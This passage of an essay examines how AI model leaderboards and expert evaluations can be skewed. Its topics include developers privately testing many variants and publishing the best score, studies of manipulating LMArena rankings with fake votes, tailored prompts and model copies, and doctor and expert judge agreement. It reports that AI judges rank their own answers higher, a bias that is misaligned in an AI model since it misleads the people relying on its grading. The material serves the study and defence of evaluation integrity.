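The main evidence that developers test this way comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 243 models and about two million battles. Researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, led the work. They began asking questions after one of their models appeared in surprisingly few battles.

The team collected random battles from January to March 2025 and counted the anonymous models that belonged to each developer. Meta had 27, which it tested in March, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Including Arena's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. None of these developers had to publish the results.

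The paper calls this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as its system could handle, and that large labs test more models because they build more. It had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as xAI and OpenAI. According to the paper, Cohere had never tested a private version before the audit and entered four for the audit's experiments, so the nine reveal little about how Arena treated Cohere earlier. The academic labs may not have known about private testing, as the paper infers, or they may have had nothing to test.

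The Cohere team entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Arena answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, since identical copies will differ by 12 points on average when the margins are about 21 points. But it doesn't refute the paper, because a developer who can publish either score can benefit from the noise by choosing the higher one.

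Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is a little more than noise would usually produce, so voters probably preferred one of them. However, the paper describes these scores as the extremes of what the two versions obtained, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Eleven points or a hundred

Arena and the Cohere team disagree most about how much private testing raises a model's score. The Cohere team's paper summarizes a simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but its main text gives about 50 points for twenty. These figures are inconsistent, because testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above.

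The estimates seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. The simulated versions differed in true strength, so the 50 or 100 points partly reflect those differences, whereas Arena's 11 points appear to come from luck alone. A 50-point gain from twenty versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. The 38-point gap between the two larger Aya models makes that conceivable, but a single pair is weak evidence.

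Arena's main argument is that fresh votes remove the effect, because a released model keeps collecting votes from people who didn't contribute to its earlier good luck. If the old votes stay in the calculation, a lucky gain of 11 points from 3,000 votes will shrink to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 1 after 27,000. The argument is therefore sound for a model on the board for months, but weaker in the first days after a launch, when the developer is most likely to advertise the score.

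New votes don't remove the real part of the gain, and Arena doesn't think they should. It argues that a good benchmark helps people find the best model, and that any sizeable boost must come from a better model. Arena also tells visitors that their votes on code-named models can "directly influence which models move forward". Choosing the version that voters like best out of 27 serves them well if the leaderboard is meant to measure preference. But if votes are a proxy for accuracy, the developer may have chosen the version whose faults voters are least likely to notice.

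### Who gets the battles and the data

A developer that serves its own model also receives the prompts that visitors type, so more battles give it more data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3%. Private tests add to the imbalance. When Cohere went from testing one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

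Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this gives visitors a better experience. It also objected to a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. Its figure for open models was 40.9%, because Arena counted models such as Llama, whose files are public but whose training data and code may not be. The paper now gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for these "open-weight" ones. The total is 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

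The audit also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena had officially retired only 47. The Bradley-Terry model can still compare retired models with new ones, but only if visitors keep asking similar things. In the paper's simulation, retiring one of four models just as the mix of tasks changed produced a different ranking. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list of them.

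To test how much Arena data helps, the Cohere team trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of it. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
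|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes this as a relative gain of 112%. Arena pointed out that the experiment used a fixed test and an AI judge, so it doesn't show that a model would gain that much from human voters. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that relationship may not hold for a model trained on very similar prompts. A large developer would also start from a much better model and have less to gain.

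The paper takes the flat exam scores as a sign that the model had adapted to Arena without improving in general. But a multiple-choice exam would hardly measure whether a model had become better at answering ordinary requests, which is a real improvement for the people who make them. Memorising old prompts would also help a developer little, since only 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

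### Llama 4 Maverick

In the spring of 2025 Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to please voters. The version that people could download from Hugging Face was different, so the score did not apply to it. When a developer publishes the score of its luckiest version, people can at least use the model that earned the score.

In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena blamed Meta for not making this clear and said that Meta had misread its policy. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles so that anyone could read the answers, and said it would test the public version and tighten its rules. Another million votes on the experimental model would not have helped, because they would only have measured more precisely a model that the public couldn't download.

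### Arena's current rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* addresses the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must publicly promise to release it within two weeks. If the two models turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public one. Arena's April 2026 rules let a developer choose a system prompt (standing instructions that shape every answer) for its public model, but the newer text omits this option.

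The rules on selection have changed less. Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test ends. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* also offered them samples of up to 20% of the votes, and Arena still shares conversations from these tests. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to label a score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. The label now applies to every model that began as an anonymous test, although the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes and gives no number.

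The Cohere team asked Arena to publish every private score and to set a firm limit on private versions, suggesting three at a time. Arena has done neither. It argues, fairly, that new votes will correct a lucky score, but readers still can't tell whether the first-place model's developer tried one version or thirty.

### Manipulated votes, prompts and entries

Everything discussed so far relies on real visitors' votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied how a dishonest developer could distort a ranking. They added manipulated data to more than 100,000 public LMArena votes on 55 models and recalculated the ranking.

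| What the manipulator adds | Limit in the study | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 10,000 votes | 15 to 20 places, depending on the method |
| Prompts that suit the model | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Copies of other models | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Prompts and copies together | Both of the above | 45 places |

The 45-place rise is an extreme case. Only nine models rose by more than ten places under the combined method, compared with 23 under the more effective form of dishonest voting. Models ranked just below a cluster of models with similar scores were the easiest to move.

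The limit of 10,000 votes is also generous, at about a tenth of the data. Rises of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the amount of manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. On Text Arena, 2% of the 9.2 million votes would be about 185,000. Arena's smaller boards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the archive and are probably much easier to manipulate.

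The experiments also left out the live site's defences, and most of them assumed that the manipulator could tell which model had written an answer. Castle's *will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes two earlier studies. In one, simulations on 1.7 million archived votes showed that a few hundred extra votes could improve a model's rank. In the other, researchers manipulated a poorly protected imitation of the leaderboard with about a thousand votes, then worked with Arena on protections such as logins, rate limits on voting, and detection of bots and malicious users. Castle sells bot detection, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it acknowledges that neither study shows what an attack on Arena would cost today.

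Manipulating prompts may be the hardest form of manipulation to police, because every vote can be honest. The manipulator only changes what people ask about, which can reverse the order of two models, just as a larger share of programmers among the voters can. Submitting copies of a model can also change the ranking, because Bradley-Terry rankings behave like a Borda count, in which an extra candidate can change the order of the others.

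Fleisig and colleagues adapt one defence from Nauru's voting system. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented tactical voting and tactical nominations there. The same tactics seem much less effective in Nauru, which gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. A similar change to the Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to wins by strong models, reduced the largest rise that added copies could produce from 15 places to 8. But the average possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so small gains would remain just as easy.

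The other proposed defences have costs of their own:

- Verified logins make fake voters more expensive, but they also put off casual visitors, and an open door is one of Arena's main attractions.
- Stopping people from viewing many battles without voting makes targeted voting harder. It could also push unsure visitors to guess, when a crowd's verdict improves if they abstain.
- Grouping prompts by language or subject and giving each group equal weight limits what a flood of similar prompts can do. Somebody then has to choose the groups, and a rarely used language could count as much as English.

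Organisers could also block batches of near-identical models and look for voters whose choices always help the same model. Both measures would do little harm to honest users, though a patient group could evade the second by spreading its votes over many accounts.

### Arena's customers

Leaderboard organisers have commercial interests too. Since September 2025, Arena has sold AI labs and other companies detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. By June 2026, revenue from this service was running at a rate of $100 million a year. That rate had more than tripled since December, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Customers pay for what they use rather than by subscription, so they can cut their spending quickly if they are unhappy.

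Some of these customers are the labs that Arena ranks, as TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* points out. Arena's answer is what it calls "structural neutrality". Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that Arena has a commercial reason to stay neutral, because the public leaderboard is its core asset and customers have to trust it. Voters also don't know which models they are judging or whether the models' makers have paid Arena.

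That makes crude favouritism unlikely. Arena still makes many decisions that affect scores without changing any votes, such as how often a model appears, when to retire it, and whether the default ranking adjusts for length. A lab that spends heavily might have more influence over those decisions than one that spends nothing, though none of these sources shows that this has happened. Arena publishes its ranking code, so outsiders can check the calculation, but it releases only a fraction of the votes.

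### Bets on the leaderboard

People with no connection to a developer can also profit from a change at the top. Two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, take bets on which company or model will lead Arena's text ranking on a given date. Both use the version without style control to settle bets. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* reports that monthly trading on Polymarket peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and fell to $4.2 million by October 2026. Polymarket's monthly figures from August 2025 onward total about $202 million. Kalshi's October volume was under $100,000. These amounts overstate the money at risk, since the same contract can change hands many times.

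On 24 November, Polymarket's price implied a 97% chance that Google would finish the month in first place. That price is a forecast of Arena's table, so it is no more evidence of quality than the table itself. These bets also differ from the sports bets that forecast so well, because anyone who bets on a model can also vote on Arena and so influence the result.

Castle describes how Kalshi paid out bets on a song that briefly topped Spotify's US chart in June 2026. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has shown that bettors were responsible. Under the terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, bets on Arena would also be paid on the uncorrected ranking, because revisions made after the contract expires don't count. Castle recommends delaying payment while a fraud review is open and keeping markets small relative to the cost of an attack.

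Private tests also create a risk of insider betting, since a developer's staff may know before anyone else that a strong model is coming. The rules on Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* ban trading by people with inside information and by employees of the organisation whose ranking settles the bet. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reports that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

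### The same questions for expert review

Strangers can't flood a panel of experts with false votes, because the organisers choose the members. This protection is very valuable, but choosing the members also gives the organisers and their funders more power over the result.

Far more money goes into expert work than into Arena. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts annualised revenue at $2 billion for Mercor and $1.5 billion for Scale AI, which both supply human expertise to AI developers. Meta invested in Scale in June 2025, and Scale's research arm helped build the Remote Labor Index. Sacra also notes that public benchmarks help Surge AI and Mercor sell data and evaluations. A company in that business gains from a test that exposes weaknesses because it can then sell the material to fix them. This gives it a reason to build hard tests, which are useful, but also to exaggerate the importance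 of failures.

The choice of tasks matters more in expert review than on Arena, where thousands of visitors supply the prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx's specialist tasks but finished well behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own work. The choice of tasks can decide the winner even when nobody cheats, but an organiser who wanted a particular result could also get it by picking suitable tasks, without influencing the judges.

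Developers can select favourable results here too. Fable 5.2's result on the Remote Labor Index comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, and developers choose which tests to mention in such announcements. Luck can also affect scores more than on Arena, because there are fewer judgements. If a developer ran ten equally good versions on 240 projects, and each had a 40% chance of success on every project, the highest score would be about 45%. The gain from luck would be smaller if the versions tended to succeed and fail on the same projects. Arena gets new votes for free, while the organisers of the index would have to find new projects that professionals had already completed.

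Training to the test is easiest when experts grade by rubric. Doctors' rubrics tend to reward warnings and follow-up questions, so a model could learn to put a dozen of them in every answer and score well while burying the one sentence the patient needed. Keeping the rubric secret makes this harder but stops outsiders from checking whether the rubric is fair. Secrecy may also not be enough if a developer buys training material from the same kind of experts who write the tests. An acceptance test is less vulnerable, because a model trained to produce work that clients will pay for has learned something close to the job itself.

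Organisers could check for this by giving some of the answers to experts who have never seen the rubric and asking which they would rather use. If a new model gained ten points on the rubric but those experts liked its answers no better than the old model's, its developer had probably trained it to meet the rubric's criteria.

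## How reliable expert judges are

New experts can expose a model trained to satisfy a rubric only if most of them would prefer the same answers. Surge AI criticized Arena's voters because its own reviewers disagreed with 52% of the voters' choices, but experts also disagree with each other.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It makes judges look better than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that chance would produce:

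kappa = (agreement found − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts.

Suppose two doctors each mark the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Both call 70 of them safe and 10 unsafe, and they disagree on the other 20, with each doctor calling ten of those safe. Their raw agreement is 80%. Each doctor called 80 answers safe, so they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of answers, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If they had agreed on 40 safe answers and 40 unsafe ones, and split the other 20 the same way, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6.

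In the 2024 check of Chatbot Arena votes, the two graduate students agreed on 79% of battles in one pairing, but their kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only about 0.15 with ties excluded.

Experts often disagree in their ordinary work too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75% of the time overall and 48% on borderline cases. In trials of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, agreement on diagnoses of major depression had a kappa of 0.28.

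### Error or a difference of opinion

The rate at which experts agree doesn't show whether their disagreements come from mistakes or from different preferences. Suppose two experts picked at random agree on 71% of comparisons between two pieces of work. This could happen if each comparison has a right answer and each expert independently finds it about 82% of the time. It could also happen if there is no right answer, and 82% of the profession prefers one piece while 18% prefers the other.

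The benefit of a larger panel depends on why the experts disagree. If the disagreements are errors, a majority of three experts will be right about 92% of the time. If they are differences of taste, the minority isn't wrong, and a larger panel will just give a better estimate of the 82%.

Organisers can partly distinguish carelessness from differences in taste by asking the same experts to judge the same work again a month later. Careless judges will often change their verdicts, while judges with different tastes will mostly repeat them. Organisers can also add missing information and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

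### Doctors marking HealthBench answers

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how models handle conversations about health. Doctors wrote its rubrics, and an AI model does the routine marking. To check the marking, 186 doctors judged whether answers met particular criteria, for example on emergency referrals or on asking for missing context. They made 60,896 judgements of 29,511 cases, usually with two doctors per case.

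The doctors agreed on 77.5% of cases. Because they passed 77% of what they marked, they would have agreed on about 65% by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75%, apparently using a different calculation.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that some doctors were stricter than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Removing the votes of seven outlying doctors lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Replacing one doctor with another would therefore change many individual marks but should barely change a model's average over thousands of cases.

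The odds that doctors disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, which would raise a 20% disagreement rate to 39%. The odds were about the same as usual when the medical question had no settled answer, so doctors can evidently agree on how an answer should handle an open question. This is some evidence against blaming expert disagreement on questions with no single answer, but these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

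Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that doctors agreed more when judging within their own specialty. But they had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had marked, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

### Professionals comparing work for GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and property sales. The experts who set the tasks needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants were chosen. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

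Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. Three experts from the relevant occupation then compared each attempt with a human professional's work, without being told which was which. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts could sometimes guess which work was the model's, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. The paper doesn't report kappa, which it describes as less suited to scores with three values. But under this scoring rule, chance alone would produce at least 50% agreement, so the equivalent of kappa is at most about 0.42.

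In a further check, new experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. In 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings, and usable but weaker in nearly half. Work that loses one of these comparisons is therefore often still usable.

Professionals also care about presentation. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, equalling or beating the human's work 47.6% of the time. It did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Telling GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for layout problems, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The experts may have been right to count formatting, since a client would object to text running off a slide, but their ranking, like Arena's, mixes accuracy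 with appearance.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Fortune's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 launch aims to silence concerns it is falling behind Google* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals 70.9% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI left GDPval out of its results table for GPT-6 Astra in September.

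GDPval's results look far better than Epoch AI's, in which no model met the employee standard on any task. GDPval gives models the full context, and a model succeeds if graders like its work at least as much as one professional's. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

### Judging inside and near one's own field

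Even a qualified expert may be judging work outside their own research. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this using long research reports that AI systems had written from scientific papers. They hired five experts through the freelance site Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. The experts read three reports on each computer science question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed.

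Two experts judged each set of reports and gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs. With three possible verdicts, they would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so kappa is at most about 0.33. The paper reports that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit when only one expert calls a tie. That can't be right, because half credit could raise 55% to 77.5% at most. Full credit would fit the figure, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

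The experts agreed on 73% of pairs when they compared one of the best systems with the weakest, but on only 55% when they compared the two best. Low agreement may therefore mean that the reports were about equally good. Some disagreement also seems to reflect taste, since one expert's rankings followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another's depended more on citations.

The researchers then compared two levels of expertise. "Near" experts chose existing questions close to their field, while "deep" experts wrote their own questions on subjects they knew very well. An AI judge's overall scores matched the near experts' preferences on 65% of pairs and the deep experts' on 57%. With only 60 and 75 pairs, the gap could easily be due to chance.

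A follow-up gives stronger evidence that near and deep experts differ. The experts reviewed 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the AI judge about whether part of a report was relevant, and they could see the judge's reasons where it had given any. Both groups insisted on their own view only about 15% to 17% of the time. Near experts switched to the AI's view more often, while deep experts were more likely to call the matter subjective. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated the 151 cases as independent when they came from only 20 reports and a handful of people.

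Near experts may have switched to the AI's view because it was right, or because they didn't know enough to resist a plausible explanation. In the second case, a panel that reads an AI's comments before voting will partly repeat the AI's opinion. Hiring people with the right job title wouldn't prevent this, because a heart surgeon is only a near expert on a question about skin disease.

### Comparing experts with the crowd

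The table puts the three evaluations side by side. The kappa figures are calculated from the published agreement rates.

| Evaluation | Judges | Agreement between experts | Kappa or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Doctors, usually two per case | 77.5% | Just under 0.4 |
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation, three per attempt | 71%, with half credit for ties | At most 0.42 |
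| Research reports | Five freelance experts, two per comparison | 55%, with no credit for ties | At most 0.33 |

On Arena's search board, users and experts picked the same winner 68% of the time when neither called a tie. If chance agreement was 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.36. This is about as well as two experts agree in these evaluations, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Still, a voter who disagrees with an expert hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because a second expert might have sided with the voter.

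Even if individual verdicts from experts and the public are equally noisy, the two groups could still rank the models differently, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that a group shares. Testing this requires both groups to judge the same answers. In the 2024 check, both groups put the models in the same order, but the models were far apart in quality and the students weren't specialists. The comparison of near and deep experts can't settle this either, because those two groups judged answers to different questions.

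### Costs and small panels

Arena's voters are unpaid, but an expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, which cost $86 at the occupation's median wage. At that rate, 1,980 comparisons would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000 for each model. Later reviews of the same task probably go faster, but experts with this much experience also tend to earn more than the median.

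The research reports were cheaper to judge. The experts earned about $31 an hour and took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, so each ranking cost about $25. When they also had to judge relevance, completeness and citations separately, the time rose to 90 minutes.

Expert review is also slow. Twenty people working full time would need more than four weeks to do 3,600 hours of grading. OpenAI released one free ChatGPT model in March 2026 and its successor in May, so a panel that started grading the first model when it launched might have reported its results only a few weeks before the successor came out.

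GDPval's published set has only five tasks per occupation, which gives 45 comparisons for each model in each occupation. Even if all 45 verdicts were independent, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% would be about 15 percentage points. An accountant choosing between two models would learn little from the accounting results alone.

The overall scores are more precise, but the 1,980 comparisons cover only 220 tasks. If the nine verdicts on each task nearly always agree, a win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Assuming OpenAI still uses the same set of tasks, GPT-5.5's 4.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 may be less certain than the number of comparisons suggests.

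Panels can be narrow in other ways. GDPval chose its occupations by their share of American wages, and the research-report study relied on five people from one freelance site. Adding more reports would not show whether other researchers share those five people's tastes.

### When the model does better than the reviewer

An expert's judgement is most useful when the expert knows more than the model. On some medical tests, doctors no longer give better answers than models. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) developed HealthBench Professional, a harder test for clinical work, and also asked doctors to answer its questions in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access.

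Doctors' answers scored 43.7 on OpenAI's test of clinical tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians. OpenAI made the test difficult on purpose, and about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses. Models have since improved, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

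The standard procedure for this test uses GPT-5.4 as the grader, so GPT-5.4 may have graded its own answers against the doctors'. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a second comparison, with human judges. One group of doctors wrote answers without AI, and a separate panel of doctors compared them with answers from several models, reviewing a total of 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the doctors on every criterion, including accuracy, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and it doesn't say in its announcement whether the panelists knew which answers came from doctors or how often they agreed with each other.

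People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so these doctors may still have been good judges. But a reviewer who marks correct answers as wrong will underrate a good model. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no medical questions correctly 95% of the time, the doctor marking it is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 14% of questions, so the doctor will give the model a score of 86%, even though the model will be right in about two thirds of those disagreements. A perfect model would score only 90%, because the doctor would count each of their own mistakes as the model's.

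Adding doctors wouldn't help if they had all learned the same outdated advice.

### AI judges as a cheaper substitute

Many evaluations now use an AI model in place of the expert. The model is inexpensive, works in minutes and can agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, matched experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. Chance would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin. The grader was less reliable on capable OpenAI models, and OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them properly.

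On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors roughly as well as they agreed with each other. However, an AI judge can match individual experts fairly often and still have a consistent bias that changes the ranking. In the research-report study, the AI judge agreed with experts on 52% of pairs, close to the 55% agreement among the experts themselves, but it ranked one system, Elicit, second of six, while the experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the experts disliked Elicit's reports partly because the researchers had changed the formatting.

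AI judges do much worse when there are no mistakes to find. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested them on creative writing in English and Chinese. Eleven trained annotators scored stories, poems and other pieces. The researchers kept only pairs that were similar in length, had no obvious errors, and included one piece that at least two of three annotators preferred. Fourteen general-purpose models picked the annotators' choice 53.9% of the time on average, barely better than chance. A small model trained to reason before choosing matched the annotators 81.8% of the time in English, so it is possible for an AI judge to do this task.

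AI judges also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown without names and in random order. To separate favouritism from real quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

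All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published averages imply that Sol placed its own answers between first and second, while the other judges placed them between fourth and fifth.

The eight models put their own answers at 3.4 on average, compared with an average of 4.5 for the places from first to eighth. A model might rank its own answer higher because it detects merits that the others miss, but that can't be true of all eight.

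The models showed this bias even without seeing any names. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the rubric also made little difference. The models may prefer answers written in their own style.

The results depended on whether judges were asked to score answers or rank them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of its competitors' answers. An organiser who looked only at the scores would have thought Terra underrated its own answers.

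The judges also ranked longer answers higher, by about 1.3 places for an answer twice as long, after allowing for which model wrote it. Arena's voters have a similar preference, so replacing them with an AI judge wouldn't necessarily remove this bias. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their blind review by doctors, so it isn't yet clear which of the eight judges agrees most closely with doctors.

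## How to choose between votes and experts, and how to combine them

Adding votes doesn't remove a bias that the voters share, while expert panels are often too small to rule out chance as the explanation for their results. Which problem is worse depends on the size of the bias, the size of the panel and how much the models differ in quality.

### 10,000 votes or 100 expert judgements

Suppose careful judges would prefer model A's answer in 45% of cases and model B's in 55%, so B is the better model. But A's answers look more impressive, which raises A's share of the crowd's votes to 53%.

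With 10,000 votes, the standard error of A's share is half a percentage point, so 53% is six standard errors above an even split. The chance that the crowd names B as the winner is about one in a billion.

Suppose 100 unbiased experts each judge one pair of answers. The standard error of A's share of their votes is 5 points, which is also how far A's true share is from an even split. A majority will wrongly choose A 13% of the time, and the vote will tie another 5% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the result will be wrong about 16% of the time. With 400 experts, the error rate falls to 2%.

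An 8-point lift is large but possible. In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained about 6 points in an even battle, though some of that gain may not have been bias.

The calculation assumes that the experts judge a random sample of the crowd's battles, that their verdicts are independent, and that they have no bias of their own. Small departures from these assumptions make the experts wrong much more often. The 400 experts would be wrong 21% of the time, instead of 2%, if A's presentation raised its share of their verdicts by 3 percentage points. They would be wrong 18% of the time if their verdicts had an average correlation of just 0.01, because 400 such verdicts carry only as much information as 80 independent ones.

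Careless mistakes matter too. If one expert verdict in five flipped at random, the 400 together would be wrong 11% of the time. Real panels can be very noisy. In *MedSonor* (2026), a study of medical audio models, six physicians chose between anonymous answers and agreed only 53% to 60% of the time, though all six judged only 18 of the same comparisons.

### When the crowd is the better choice

Write g for the number of points between A's true share and 50%, and b for the number of points that the crowd's bias adds to A's share. In the example, g is 5 and b is 8. Whenever b is larger than g, more votes only make the wrong result more certain. When b is smaller, the crowd will eventually get the order right, and n votes are worth about

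n × ((g − b) / g)²

unbiased expert judgements. If the bias in the example were 4 points instead of 8, 10,000 votes would be worth 400 expert judgements. If it were 3 points, they would be worth 1,600.

The table shows how often each group would name the wrong model.

| Careful judges prefer A | Crowd votes for A | 10,000 votes wrong | 100 experts wrong | 400 experts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
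| 45% | 53% | Almost always | 16% | 2% |
| 45% | 49% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| 45% | 47% | Almost never | 16% | 2% |
| 35% | 43% | Almost never | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 49% | 51% | 98% | 42% | 34% |

In the fourth row, the crowd has the same 8-point bias as in the first, but B is better by enough to win anyway, so paying experts to confirm the result would waste money.

In the last row, a bias of only 2 points misleads the crowd, but the experts aren't much help either, because it would take about 10,000 of them to cut their error rate to 2%. Since B is better by so little, someone choosing between these two models might as well pick the cheaper one.

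### Five questions about the task

Nobody knows g and b in advance, but answering some questions about the task gives a rough idea of them and of how much accuracy is worth paying for.

- Can the voter see the error? Anyone can tell that a joke fell flat, but few people would notice that a drug dose was twice what it should be. Presentation has the most influence when voters can't see what is wrong with the content.
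- Is the user's taste the target? If it is, a liking for headings or a warm tone is part of what the votes should measure, and b is zero.
- How close are the models? A 100-point lead on Arena would survive most plausible biases, but the gaps within the top ten would not.
- What does a wrong choice cost? In the first row of the table, going from 100 experts to 400 cuts the chance of error by about 14 points. At $86 each, the cost of a first review in GDPval, the extra 300 judgements would cost about $26,000. They are worth buying only if choosing the worse model would cost more than about $190,000.
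- Does the buyer need an absolute standard? A buyer who needs to know whether the work is acceptable has to ask that directly, whoever the judges are.

### Casual chat, web design and medical advice

Votes are the natural choice for casual chat because the aim is to measure users' taste, users can see most of the faults that matter to them, and a wrong choice does little harm. The main problem is that Arena's voters may be asking about something else, such as programming, or just testing the models. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of the well-known test question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

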